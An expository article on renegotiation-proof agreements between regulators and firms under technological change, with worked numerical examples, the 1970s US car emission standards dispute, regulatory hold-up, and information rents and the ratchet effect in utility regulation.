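# Renegotiation-proof agreements between regulators and firms when technology changes what can be done

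## An agreement made before the technology is known

An agreement is renegotiation-proof if it never reaches a point at which both parties would accept different terms. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s for private contracts between employers and workers or buyers and sellers, but it applies equally to regulation. A regulatory agreement is a set of terms fixed in advance between a public authority and a firm. It may be a contract, a licence, a code, a statute or a pledge.

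Agreements between regulators and firms often come before the technology they govern. A legislature sets an emission limit for cars before anyone has built a device that meets it. A utility accepts a price formula before a cheaper turbine exists. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, publish safety commitments for models they have not yet trained. By the time the terms matter, the feasible set (the actions that are physically and technically possible) has changed, and one or both sides may want to renegotiate. A firm that expects success to bring harsher terms will take this into account from the start, and may not invest at all. The possibility of renegotiation therefore limits what the parties can secure when they sign.

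### The order of events

Watson (2005), in *Contract, Mechanism Design, and Technological Detail*, divides a contractual relationship into eight dates. A licence for a new industrial process fits this scheme.

| Date | Event | In the case of a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The parties sign | Regulator and firm settle the conditions for approval |
| 2 | Investment, then arrival of the state | The firm develops the process; both sides learn how it performs |
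| 3 | Interim renegotiation | They may rewrite the conditions before anyone invokes them |
| 4 | Play of the mechanism | The regulator declares for or against approval |
| 5 | Ex post renegotiation | They may bargain over the result of that declaration |
| 6 | Action | The plant opens, or it does not |
| 7 | Last renegotiation | They may still adjust payments |
| 8 | Enforcement | A court compels any payment due |

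The state is everything relevant that the parties learn after signing, including costs, preferences and the feasible set. It may depend on chance, the firm's own investment, or both. Date 7 matters only where the contract would waste money, and Watson soon drops it. The difference between Dates 3 and 5 matters more. At Date 3 the parties know the state but have not yet used the agreement. At Date 5 they also know what the agreement is about to impose on them, and if that is bad for both, they have a strong reason to change it. Watson assumes that the action at Date 6 happens once and cannot be undone. Many real licences run for years, so the sequence repeats, and each round starts from the terms set in the last.

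### What both sides can see and a court cannot

Both parties learn the state at Date 2, but neither can prove it to a court or other outsider who enforces the agreement. Contract theorists call such a state observable but unverifiable. For example, engineers from the regulator and the firm may watch the same trials and come away equally sure that a process is safe enough, but they rely on experience and a sense of which failures matter, which a judge would find hard to assess. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) make the same point about performance pay in employment: a court can enforce the contract only if it can verify the performance, and verifiable measures are hard to find.

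If a court could verify the state, the parties could write a choice rule, which lists the outcome the agreement is meant to produce in each state, and the court would apply it. Maskin and Moore (1999), in *Implementation and Renegotiation*, call this mechanism trivial. A similar device used in practice is the trigger, a measured condition that automatically changes the parties' duties. A trigger works only to the extent that the measurement matches the state.

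Without verification, the agreement has to rely on what the parties choose to report or do. A mechanism is a procedure, fixed in advance, that turns those reports or choices into an outcome. A choice rule is implementable if some mechanism yields the intended outcome in every state when the parties act in their own interest.

Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, gives an example in which an energy authority must pick one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob, without knowing how much they care about the future. In state 1, they care little. Alice ranks the fuels gas, oil, coal, nuclear, and Bob ranks them nuclear, oil, coal, gas. In state 2, they care a great deal, partly because they expect technical advances. Alice then ranks the fuels nuclear, gas, coal, oil, and Bob ranks them oil, gas, coal, nuclear. The authority wants a fuel that each consumer ranks first or second, so it wants oil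 in state 1 and gas in state 2.

Asking Alice and Bob which state it is does not work, because Alice prefers gas to oil in both states and will always report state 2, while Bob prefers oil to gas in both and will always report state 1. Maskin instead has Alice choose Top or Bottom while Bob chooses Left or Right. Top and Left give oil, Top and Right coal, Bottom and Left nuclear, and Bottom and Right gas. In state 1, Bob does better with Left whatever Alice does, and Alice then prefers Top, so the outcome is oil. In state 2, Alice does better with Bottom whatever Bob does, and Bob then prefers Right, so the outcome is gas. The authority gets the right fuel in each state without having to find out the state.

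### How the feasible set changes

Technology can make new actions possible. Suppose a waste licence names two methods of disposal and chemists later invent a third. The licence has no term covering the new method, so whether the firm may use it depends on how the licence happened to be drafted. The firm may use it if the licence permits everything it does not forbid, but not if the licence forbids everything it does not list.

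A change in the cost of an existing option is less serious than the arrival of a new one. The parties could name every option when they signed, but once a scrubber that used to cost more than the plant becomes cheap, the two sides rank the options differently. The line between the two cases is not always sharp, since an action too expensive for anyone to consider is close to one that does not exist. The test for the agreement is whether the parties could have described the action when they signed.

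A firm may also be able to hide what it can do, for example by telling the regulator that no cleaner process exists when one is running in its laboratory. The state is then not even observable, because only the firm sees it, and a mechanism that needs the regulator to make an informed choice at Date 4 can no longer be relied on.

Maskin and Moore's theory centers on changes in cost. Their agents always know the state, and the set of alternatives stays fixed while the agents' rankings of them change. They concede in a footnote that the feasible alternatives will generally depend on the state, as when technologies differ, but set the issue aside. Their model can include a new action if the parties were able to name it in advance, but the agreement then needs a fallback for states in which nobody can carry it out.

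### Renegotiation, unilateral change and breach

Renegotiation means replacing agreed terms with new ones that both parties accept. Neeman and Pavlov (2013), in *Ex post renegotiation-proof mechanism design*, also use the word only for changes by mutual consent. The old terms stand until both sides accept new ones. The default outcome is what the old terms prescribe if the talks fail, and neither side has to accept anything it likes less than that.

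Private parties cannot easily give up the power to renegotiate. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, note that courts do not usually interfere when both sides want to replace a contract. A clause forbidding renegotiation does not prevent this, because the parties can agree to drop that clause too. Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2026), in *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*, quote Justice Cardozo in an American case, *Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration Co.*: "The clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other."

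A unilateral change is one that a party makes to the terms without the other's consent, as when a legislature amends a statute, an agency revises a code, or a company rewrites a pledge that it had published on its own authority. People often call these changes renegotiation, and the other side may have been consulted, but its agreement wasn't required. In a true renegotiation, a party that dislikes the new proposal can insist on the old terms, which a unilateral change removes. Attar and colleagues also distinguish renegotiation from contracts that one side can void alone, which a separate body of work covers, and their remedy depends on the weaker party keeping access to the original options until it agrees to give them up. The distinction is easy to miss in regulation because the state is often both a party to the agreement and the source of the law that governs it. A government department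 may have signed the agreement, while the legislature above it can change the law under which a court would enforce it.

Breach does not change the terms of an agreement. The party that fails to perform bears the consequence set by the agreement or the general law. Watson treats breach as an option within the contract, so a party may either perform or breach and pay damages. On that view, a firm that exceeds its emission limit and pays the fine has chosen one of the outcomes the agreement provides for. If the fine is smaller than the cost of compliance, the regulator should have expected the breach, and the remedy is a larger fine or a higher chance of detection.

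### A licence that fails when the parties can bargain

Maskin and Moore introduce their problem with an example of two agents, three alternatives and two states, which is easily adapted to licensing. Outcome *a* is a licence on the agreed terms, *b* is refusal, and *c* is a licence on terms harsher for the firm. The firm always ranks them *a*, *c*, *b*. The regulator ranks them *c*, *a*, *b* if the technology turns out to be manageable and *b*, *c*, *a* if it does not. The parties want *a* in the manageable state and *b* in the other. The payoffs below are invented to fit these rankings, and neither party pays the other.

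| Outcome | Firm, in either state | Regulator, if manageable | Regulator, if unmanageable |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: licence on agreed terms | 10 | 5 | −9 |
| *b*: refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *c*: licence on harsher terms | 4 | 8 | −3 |

Without renegotiation, a simple mechanism is enough. The regulator chooses between *a* and *b*, and no court has to know anything about the technology. In the manageable state, the regulator compares 5 with 0 and grants the licence. In the unmanageable state, it compares −9 with 0 and refuses.

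Suppose that the regulator refuses in the manageable state. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change would make one party better off without making another worse off. Refusal is not Pareto-optimal in this state, because both *a* and *c* are better than *b* for both sides, so they will bargain. Maskin and Moore represent the result by a renegotiation function, h(*a*, θ), which gives the outcome that the parties bargain to from any default outcome *a*, including refusal, in state θ. They assume that both parties can predict the result, that it is Pareto-optimal, and that neither party ends up worse off than under the default.

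Whether the mechanism works depends on how the parties bargain after a refusal and on how harsh the harsher terms are. If the firm can make a final offer, it proposes *a*, and the regulator accepts 5 rather than 0. Refusing has gained the regulator nothing, so the mechanism still works. If the regulator can make the final offer, it proposes *c*, and the firm accepts 4 rather than 0. The regulator will then refuse on purpose, because bargaining after a refusal gives it 8, while an honest grant gives it 5. A common compromise between these extremes is the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome with the largest product of the two parties' gains over the default. The product is 10 × 5 = 50 for *a* and 4 × 8 = 32 for *c*, so the parties settle on *a*. If the harsher terms left the firm with 7 instead of 4, both parties would still rank the outcomes the same way, but the product for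 *c* would be 56 and the mechanism would fail again.

The prospect of renegotiation can discourage the firm from investing in the first place. Suppose the firm must spend 3 on development before anyone knows the state, and the two states are equally likely. If it can count on *a* in the manageable state, its expected return is 5, so it invests. If it expects *c* instead, its expected return falls to 2 and it stays out. This is a hold-up problem, in which one party uses later bargaining to take part of the return on an investment the other has already made. The regulator also loses, because it gets nothing without a technology to license, whereas a secure licence would have given it an expected 2.5.

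Taking the choice away from the regulator does not solve the problem. A licence that guarantees *a* in every state would not be renegotiated, because *a* is the firm's favourite and the firm would not give it up. But the regulator would not sign such a licence, because it gives the regulator 5 in one state and −9 in the other, an expected loss of 2. A different procedure would not help either, because Maskin and Moore prove that no mechanism can secure the intended rule if refusal always leads to *c* in the manageable state.

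Renegotiation does not undermine every agreement. In Maskin's energy example, coal is the only fuel that Alice and Bob would both agree to abandon, and they would replace it with oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. The authority wanted those fuels in those states, so neither consumer can gain by steering towards coal, and the choice rule still works. The licence is fragile because the outcome meant to deter the regulator from a needless refusal would be renegotiated into one that the regulator prefers to the agreed terms.

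### Writing the later change into the first agreement

If the parties can foresee that they will renegotiate, and to what, they might as well write the result down at the start. Brennan and Watson (2013), in *The Renegotiation-Proofness Principle and Costly Renegotiation*, state the idea formally: any payoffs, state by state, that the parties can reach with renegotiation they can also reach with a mechanism under which no renegotiation occurs in equilibrium. Neeman and Pavlov credit the principle to Dewatripont, whose study of long-term labour contracts, *Renegotiation and Information Revelation Over Time* (1989), showed how information that comes out under a contract can give both sides a reason to rewrite it. (Game theorists also call some equilibria of repeated games renegotiation-proof. That is a separate idea, about whether players would really carry out a punishment that hurts them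 all, and Safronov and Strulovici, in *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, review it.)

In the licence example, with the regulator making the final offer, the parties could replace the choice between *a* and *b* with a choice between *c* and *b*. The regulator would choose *c* in the manageable state and *b* in the other. Bargaining would have led to the same outcomes, so this agreement is renegotiation-proof. But the firm still expects 2 and still does not invest. The principle limits the search to agreements that the parties will not renegotiate, and none of these may produce the outcome they wanted.

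If a contract can cover everything, the freedom to renegotiate it later can only hurt the parties, judged from the time of signing. Dewatripont and Maskin illustrate this with a teacher who announces an exam for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday the exam has served its purpose, and everyone would rather cancel it. Pupils who expect this do not study. A regulator that threatens to close a plant unless the firm develops a cleaner process may face the same difficulty when the time comes to carry out the threat.

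Brennan and Watson find that the principle fails in some settings where renegotiation is costly. If the parties must pay lawyers to renegotiate, for instance, the first agreement may contain no term that gives them the same payoffs as renegotiating would. Brennan and Watson also prove that the parties can implement more outcomes as renegotiation becomes more expensive, so a slow amendment procedure can be worth having for this reason alone. In the licence example, refusing in order to extract *c* gains the regulator 3. If the hearings and delay of reopening the terms lower its payoff by 4, refusing leaves it with 4 instead of 5, so it grants the licence immediately.

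Another solution is to design the bargaining itself. *Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey, 1994) shows that parties can typically obtain efficient investment if the first contract fixes the default options and gives one side all the bargaining power. A licence that gave the firm the final offer after any refusal would do this, since refusal would then lead back to *a*. Maskin and Moore doubt that this solves the problem, because the parties might abandon the contract along with its bargaining rules.

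Most of the literature makes the demanding assumption that whoever drafts the agreement can predict exactly how the parties will renegotiate each outcome. Neeman and Pavlov drop this assumption and ask which agreements survive under every plausible renegotiation procedure. They find that with two parties, there is sometimes no such agreement.

An even bigger assumption is that the parties can foresee the technology. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, list the reasons economists usually give for why real contracts leave things out: contingencies are hard to foresee, there are too many to write down cheaply, and enforcing a contract in court is costly. All three apply to a technology that nobody has built. Parties can write in a price for a scrubber that may become cheap, but not for a device that neither of them has imagined.

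The principle also does not cover unilateral change, because it relies on both parties having to consent. If a legislature can impose *c* by a vote once the technology proves manageable, the firm will expect 4 in that state even if the licence specifies *a*.

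## Car emission standards that no car could yet meet, 1970 to 1999

The firm in the licence example fears that the regulator will toughen the terms once the technology works. In the 1970s, by contrast, the regulator of American car makers had announced tough terms in advance and risked having to soften them if the technology was not developed. Limits of this kind are called technology-forcing standards. The regulator sets them beyond what is currently possible, in the hope that firms will find a way to comply.

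### A 90% cut and a way out

Earlier federal law had tied car emission limits to what existing technology could achieve, and progress was slow. On 31 December 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require instead that cars of the 1975 model year emit at least 90% less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide than the 1970 limits allowed. It also required a 90% cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. In June 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the first two limits at 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile.

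Congress knew that the manufacturers might fail, so it let them apply for a single one-year suspension of the deadline. The head of the EPA could grant one only if he found that the suspension was essential to the public interest, that the manufacturers had made all good faith efforts, that the applicant had shown that effective technology was not available in time, and that a continuing study by the National Academy of Sciences did not indicate otherwise. This was a mechanism in the sense used above, because whether the deadline held depended on what the EPA concluded about the state, chiefly whether the technology existed.

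Volvo applied first, in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors followed within weeks. The EPA had data from 500 test vehicles, 384 run by car makers and 116 by makers of catalysts and reactors. Only one car had met both limits, and none had met them for the 50,000 miles the law required. The EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, nevertheless refused all five applications in May. He reasoned that the companies had not proved the technology unavailable, since they could probably comply by 1975 if they improved the systems they already had.

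### What the court could not verify

The manufacturers appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal court of appeals in Washington. Its decision in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) concentrated on how the EPA had made its prediction. The agency multiplied a car's emissions at 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor to estimate its emissions at 50,000. For Ford it used factors of 0.80 for hydrocarbons and 0.83 for carbon monoxide, which implied that the cars would get cleaner with age. The academy had used a factor of 2.5. General Motors had barely tested the type of catalyst that the EPA preferred, so the agency took a General Motors car with no converter and used results mainly from Fords to calculate how it would perform with one. The forecast for the three big companies therefore rested on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car.

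The academy had concluded that the technology was not yet available, though it thought the larger manufacturers might meet the standards under certain conditions. The court held that the companies had made their case with road data and that the EPA had not shown its forecast to be reliable. But it couldn't order a suspension, because Ruckelshaus had not ruled on whether one was in the public interest or whether the companies had acted in good faith. It sent the case back to him and gave him 60 days to decide.

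Chief Judge Bazelon agreed with the result but objected that judges should not be assessing the engineering. He wrote that he did not know enough to say whether the extrapolations and adjustments were valid. Contract theorists call a state unverifiable when a court has this difficulty. Here even the two parties disagreed about the state, although they had the same test results.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

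Manufacturers could not sell a car that failed certification, so in theory the EPA could shut down the industry. But about one American job in seven depended on car production, and the D.C. Circuit remarked that this authority "would undoubtedly never be exercised." Senator Muskie, the bill's main sponsor, had said during the debate that he expected Congress to step in if a shutdown looked likely. The agreement was therefore not renegotiation-proof, because both sides would abandon a shutdown as soon as they reached it.

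The manufacturers' threat was to reach the deadline without a car that complied, and it was much stronger if they all did so together. The EPA held that it could refuse a suspension as long as the industry could meet basic demand for new cars, even if some models disappeared, and the court was inclined to agree. A company that failed alone might then lose its customers to its rivals. But the court doubted that this would happen to one of the big three. If any of them failed, it expected the government to lower the standard to whatever that company could achieve.

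Ford seemed to be ahead, because General Motors had bet on a different catalyst. The lead could hurt Ford, since cleaner cars accelerated and handled less well and cost more to build. If the EPA relaxed the standard at the last minute, Ford would have tooled up for a limit that its rivals did not have to meet.

An EPA official, George Allen, had argued at the hearings for refusing the suspension, because the agency could relax the standard later if it wrongly refused, but could hardly take back a delay it had wrongly granted. The court disagreed, partly because late relief would penalise the carmaker furthest ahead in meeting the standard. It also thought a year's delay would do little harm to the air, since the limits for 1974 models already cut hydrocarbons by 80% and carbon monoxide by 69% compared with uncontrolled cars.

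The judges insisted that allowing some flexibility in 1975 made the 1976 deadline firmer. But the manufacturers could just as well have learned that they would get more time if enough of them were unready.

### The converter arrives and the deadline moves

Ruckelshaus granted the suspension in April 1973. For 1975 models, he set interim limits of 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, with stricter limits in California. These interim limits were far looser than the statutory ones, but tight enough that most 1975 cars came with a catalytic converter.

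Because a catalytic converter treats the exhaust after it leaves the engine, manufacturers could keep the piston engine, in which they had invested billions of dollars, although Congress had hoped that they would also study new kinds of engine. The feasible set for car makers also depended partly on oil companies, because lead in petrol ruins the catalyst. In December 1972 the EPA therefore issued a rule to make petrol with no more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon generally available by July 1974. Texaco had said that it could not get below 0.07 grams at the pump.

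Once converters were on the road, manufacturers could no longer claim that exhaust could not be cleaned, but they could still argue that the last part of the 90% cut was too expensive or due too soon. Congress postponed the full standards in 1974 and again in 1977, when it moved the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981 and permanently loosened the nitrogen oxide limit. *Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms* (Breitscheidel and Gersbach, 2005) treats the episode as a case of hold-up and notes that the industry had claimed before the 1977 amendments that the standards would shut down factories.

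The power to change the statute was unilateral, but the companies had asked for the change, so in substance this was a renegotiation.

### Firms that all refuse to invest

Gersbach and Glazer (1999), in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, describe how firms can hold up a regulator by refusing to invest, whereas in the usual hold-up problem the firm invests and the other party exploits it. Many rules work only if firms first make an irreversible investment that lowers the cost of complying. A firm that expects such a rule can decline to invest, so compliance stays expensive and the regulator has to drop the rule.

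In an invented example, three car makers each emit 10 tonnes of pollution, and each tonne does harm worth 3. The regulator announces that every firm must cut 5 tonnes by a deadline. Before then, a firm can spend 6 on a device that removes up to 7 tonnes. The device costs almost nothing to run, but firms leave it off if there is no rule. A firm without the device can cut pollution only by making fewer cars, which costs it 4 per tonne. At the deadline, the regulator sees which firms have invested and either enforces the rule on everyone or drops it.

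If all three firms invest, they spend 18 and prevent harm worth 45, so the rule is worth having. If none invests, enforcing the rule would cost them 3 × 20 = 60 to prevent the same harm, so the regulator doesn't enforce it. If just one invests, enforcement costs the other two 40, which is less than 45, so the regulator enforces the rule.

The table gives one firm's gain or loss, depending on what the others do. The last two columns show what happens if each firm receives permits for 5 tonnes and can sell those it doesn't need.

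| Other firms that invest | Fixed limit: refuse | Fixed limit: invest | Permits: refuse | Permits: invest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −6 | 0 | +2 |
| One | −20 | −6 | −20 | +2 |
| Two | −20 | −6 | −20 | −6 |

Under the fixed limit, a firm wants to invest only if another firm does. Either all three invest or none does, and the firms are better off if none does. Karp, an economist at Berkeley, finds the same pattern for emission allowances that firms cannot trade, where each firm's decision to invest gives the others more reason to invest.

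With tradable permits, firms can no longer protect themselves by all refusing to invest. A firm that invests emits only 3 tonnes and has 2 permits to spare. Firms without the device will pay up to 4 for each permit, because cutting a tonne by making fewer cars costs them that much. A lone investor therefore earns 8 from its permits and makes a profit of 2. In every row of the table the firm does better by investing, so all three invest. Nobody then needs to buy a permit, and the price falls to almost nothing. Gersbach and Glazer likewise find an equilibrium in which every firm invests and the government imposes the rule, even if no permits change hands. A lack of trade may therefore mean that firms have cut a great deal of pollution, rather than that the market has failed.

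The example depends on the regulator having to either enforce the whole rule or drop it. If it could excuse individual firms, it would excuse every firm without the device, because forcing one to cut 5 tonnes costs 20 and prevents only 15 of harm. No firm would then invest under the fixed limit. The same problem arises with permits if the regulator can issue extra ones to firms that did not prepare. Requate (2005) adds, in the survey *Dynamic incentives by environmental policy instruments*, that taxes may give stronger long-term incentives than permits if the regulator is myopic. This is probably because the permit price falls as clean technology spreads, whereas a tax stays the same until someone changes it.

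### Why a tax may fail

A tax on emissions may not avoid the problem, even though a firm that refuses to invest has to pay it, because the regulator chooses the rate and may prefer a low one once the chance to invest has passed. Breitscheidel and Gersbach model this with two firms that sell the same product and compete by choosing how much to make. In their model, the regulator cannot punish a firm directly for failing to invest, because it could not prove the failure in court. It can only tax emissions, and it sets the rate that is best for society after seeing who has invested.

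The following illustrative numbers satisfy the conditions of the model. Production costs nothing, and the price is 30 minus total output. Each unit a dirty firm makes does harm worth 6. A firm can become clean by investing 54.

| Firms that invest | Best tax per dirty unit | Clean firm's profit after investment | Dirty firm's profit | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 100 | 280 |
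| One | 6 | 90 | 36 | 288 |
| Both | – | 46 | – | 292 |

Society is best off if both firms invest. If neither does, the regulator sets no tax, because the two firms face little competition and already hold output down to 20 units. The best output, even allowing for the pollution, would be 24, and a tax would reduce output further. The firms can foresee this, and a firm that invests first earns 90 instead of 100, so it waits. If both did invest, neither would want to go back, because a lone dirty firm earns only 36. The tax therefore makes it possible for both firms to invest but doesn't ensure that they will, and they would rather neither did.

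In this example the lone dirty firm makes 6 units and pays 36 in tax, which goes to consumers. If the regulator gave that money to the clean firm instead, investing first would bring 126, and the firms could no longer gain by waiting. *How to get firms to invest* (Gersbach 2002) proposed a similar scheme, in which a firm that complies receives a subsidy paid for by one that does not. The scheme is credible only if its rates are also the best ones for society whatever the firms have done, so that the regulator never has a reason to change them. Breitscheidel and Gersbach find, however, that no self-financing scheme can get both firms to invest if they compete on price rather than quantity.

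### Did the firms hold back?

There was reason to suspect the car makers. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest for conspiring to delay emission controls, and the case ended in a consent decree. Ruckelshaus criticised them for not working closely with suppliers, which he thought had slowed development, and for driving only a few test cars as far as 20,000 miles. Breitscheidel and Gersbach cite work by Weimann on a "cartel of silence" among engineers, which kept governments from learning that tighter limits were possible.

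The evidence that the technology really was late is at least as good. The academy, which had no stake in delay, also found the technology unavailable. Catalyst and reactor makers had a strong incentive to show that their products worked, but their tests did not settle the matter either. The EPA expressly made no finding of bad faith, and the court noted that the companies had handed over all the data there was. Manufacturers also needed about two years to tool up for a new model, so a device that worked in the laboratory in 1973 could easily have come too late for the 1975 cars.

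The two explanations are hard to separate because a firm that tries and fails looks much like one that never tried hard. Breitscheidel and Gersbach say their model suits research with a high chance of success, and in 1972 neither the regulators nor the companies could be sure that a converter would last 50,000 miles. The model fits the years after 1975 better, when the device existed and the companies still won delays. But the companies' behaviour was never as stark as the theory predicts, since they invested, complained, obtained more time and eventually complied.

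Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, offers an explanation for this middle course. He observes that firms did invest, although simple logic predicts that they would not, because the government would always relent. In his model, an agency always wants to enforce the standard, since its budget depends on the congressional committee that wrote the standard. The president would prefer to grant relief if firms are unprepared, but may be too weak or too busy to overrule the agency. The firm does not know whether the president will do so, and puts the chance of relief at *p*.

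The firm can improve its cars early, at a cost of *a* times the square of the improvement, or at the last minute, at a cost of *b* times the square, where *b* is larger. In the final period of the model, it makes this fraction of the early improvement that would be best for society:

(1 − *p*)(*a* + *b*) / (*a* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

If last-minute changes cost three times as much as early ones, the fraction is 80% when the firm sees an even chance of relief and about 31% when it is 90% sure of relief. Moderate doubt about the government's resolve does less damage than one might expect, because a firm that guesses wrong must make costly last-minute changes. The president in Kleit's model also has a reason to refuse relief early on, even when he could grant it, because granting it would show firms that they need not prepare next time.

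Fuel economy standards followed a similar course. Congress set them in 1975 for model years from 1978 onwards, and Kleit reports that firms made long-term investments to meet them. In 1984 and 1985 the firms still asked for relief. The government granted it, but only after the affected model years had begun. By then, the firms could have met the standards only by restricting which cars they sold.

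*Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao 1988) also applied game theory to the emission standards. Kleit groups Yao's 1985 work with models in which the government can commit to a standard but does not know the firm's costs. Kleit instead assumes that everyone knows the costs but the firm is uncertain about the government. The 1972 dispute involved both kinds of uncertainty, since the EPA had to guess what General Motors could build, and General Motors had to guess whether the EPA would insist on it. A firm whose abilities are hidden has another reason for caution, because good results may bring a stricter standard next time (the ratchet effect).

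## Regulated firms that know their own costs, 1985 to 2013

In the dispute over the 1975 car standards, the EPA and the manufacturers had the same test results. The regulator of a water company or a bus network usually has much less information than the firm, which runs the pumps or buses every day and knows far better how cheaply it could run them. In the 1980s economists began to study how such a firm behaves when it expects the regulator to act on whatever the regulator learns about its costs. They found that the firm's behavior depends on how firmly the regulator can bind itself in advance.

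### The price of not knowing

*Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (Armstrong and Sappington, 2005) sets out the standard model, which goes back to Baron and Myerson (1982). In a simple version, a regulator buys output from a single firm on behalf of consumers, who value *q* units at 10*q* − *q*²/2. The firm's cost per unit is either 2 or 4, with equal probability, and only the firm knows which. The regulator wants to maximize the value consumers get minus what the firm is paid, and it gives the firm's profit no weight.

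If the regulator knew the firm's cost, it would ask for output up to the point where one more unit is worth what it costs, which is 8 units from a low-cost firm and 6 from a high-cost firm. It would pay the low-cost firm 16 and the high-cost firm 24, just enough to cover their costs. Consumers would gain 32 with the low-cost firm and 18 with the high-cost firm, an average of 25.

A regulator that doesn't know the firm's costs cannot get this result. A low-cost firm would claim high costs, collect 24 for 6 units that cost it only 12, and keep the other 12. To persuade it to admit its low costs, the regulator has to leave it at least as much profit as it could make by lying. Economists call this profit an information rent, because the firm keeps it only because the regulator doesn't know its costs. With a rent of 12, consumers gain 20 if the firm has low costs and 18 if it has high costs, an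 average of 19.

The regulator can do better by asking a high-cost firm to produce less. If it asks for 4 units instead of 6, consumers gain 16 from a high-cost firm instead of 18. But a low-cost firm could then gain 2 per unit on only 4 units by lying, so its rent falls from 12 to 8 and consumers gain 24 from it instead of 20. The average rises to 20, the best the regulator can do. At 3 units the average falls to 19.75.

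The regulator deliberately sets output inefficiently low, only to keep the rent down. A regulator that cared about profit would reduce output less. It would ask a high-cost firm for 5 units if it valued a unit of profit half as much as a unit of consumer gain, and for the efficient 6 if it valued them equally.

### An offer that both sides would accept

Suppose the firm provides the service for two periods of equal importance and its cost stays the same. With full commitment, the regulator signs a contract for both periods and never changes it. The best such contract repeats the one-period terms. Consumers expect to gain 40 over the two periods, and a low-cost firm earns a rent of 16.

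By the second period, however, the regulator can tell the firm's cost from the contract it chose in the first. If the firm has high costs, the regulator would like to raise its output from 4 to 6. The extra 2 units are worth 10 to consumers and cost 8, a joint gain of 2, so the firm has no reason to object. If the firm has low costs, the regulator would like to stop paying the rent of 8, but the firm would object because it would lose the 8 that the regulator saved.

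A renegotiable long-term contract protects the firm's rent, because the regulator can't change the contract without the firm's consent. It does not prevent the increase in output, because both sides want it once the firm has picked its contract. By then the low output, like the teacher's exam, has served its purpose.

A low-cost firm will anticipate this. If it claims to have high costs, it can earn 8 on 4 units in the first period and 12 on 6 units in the second. To get it to report its costs truthfully, the regulator has to let it earn 20 over the two periods instead of 16. In the second period, consumers are 2 better off if the firm has high costs but 4 worse off if it has low costs, so on average they lose 1, and their expected total falls from 40 to 39.

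By the renegotiation-proofness principle, the parties could write the 6 units into the contract at the start with the same result. Armstrong and Sappington explain that a regulator in this position can still promise the firm a certain profit, but cannot promise to deliver it inefficiently. That inefficiency had kept the low-cost firm's rent at 8.

Laffont and Tirole (1990), in *Adverse Selection and Renegotiation in Procurement*, credit Dewatripont with the general result that when one side has private information, the parties will usually want to change the best long-term contract later. Laffont and Tirole fully solved the case of a regulator and a firm that meet twice, and linked it to an older puzzle about a monopolist that sells durable goods. Customers who expect the seller to cut its price later will wait, even if they would have paid the higher price. A low-cost firm that expects the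 regulator to improve the terms for high-cost firms has a similar reason to delay revealing that its costs are low.

### When it pays to learn slowly

The regulator has a problem once it is certain that the firm has high costs. If some low-cost firms had also chosen the high-cost contract, the regulator would hesitate to raise output in the second period, because each extra unit would add 2 to a low-cost firm's rent. The regulator may therefore prefer not to learn the firm's cost immediately.

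The regulator can arrange this by making a low-cost firm indifferent between the two contracts, so that it picks the high-cost one with some probability *y*. There are then *y* low-cost firms on that contract for every high-cost firm. Raising a high-cost firm's output *q* slightly gains 6 − *q* per unit from that firm and costs 2*y* per unit in extra rent, so the regulator sets output at 6 − 2*y* units. Output is therefore 6 if no low-cost firm picks the high-cost contract and falls to 4, the level under full commitment, if they all do.

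In the first period, a low-cost firm that hides makes between 4 and 6 units when it should make 8. If the regulator chooses the best first-period output for each value of *y*, consumers' expected gain is 16 + 4/(1 + *y*) in the first period and 19 + 2*y* − *y*² in the second. The table adds these gains for two equal periods and for a second period that counts three times as much as the first.

| Chance that a low-cost firm hides | First period | Second period | Total, equal periods | Total, second period counts triple |
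|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 19 | 39 | 77 |
| 1/2 | 18.67 | 19.75 | 38.42 | 77.92 |
| 4/5 | 18.22 | 19.96 | 38.18 | 78.10 |
| 1 | 18 | 20 | 38 | 78 |
| *Full commitment* | 20 | 20 | 40 | 80 |

If the two periods count equally, the regulator does best to learn the cost immediately and accept the extra rent. Slow learning is better only if the second period counts more than 16/9, or about 1.8 times, as much as the first. This is realistic if the first period is the opening year or two of a long licence and the second stands for all the years after it. Armstrong and Sappington likewise find that the regulator benefits from hiding only if the future counts substantially more than the present. They add that the regulator never wants every low-cost firm to hide, which is why 4/5 is better than 1 in the last column.

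The result is stronger if costs can take any value in a range instead of just two values. Laffont and Tirole found that a regulator facing renegotiation could still get every type of firm to reveal its exact cost in the first period, but would never choose to.

### Short-term contracts and the ratchet effect

A regulator may be unable to commit beyond the current period, because the law limits the length of its contracts or because its successor can ignore them. The firm then has no earlier contract to rely on. Once it has shown that its costs are low, the regulator will pay it 16 for 8 units and leave it no profit. A firm that foresees this has a reason to perform badly, which is known as the ratchet effect.

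Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole studied the ratchet effect in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1985), where the authority could use only linear payment schemes. Laffont and Tirole allowed more general contracts in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (1988). In *Turning the Ratchet* (2025), Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei credit these works with the first models of the effect. They find that an authority dealing with many agents can recover some of its power to commit if all the agents see when it breaks a promise.

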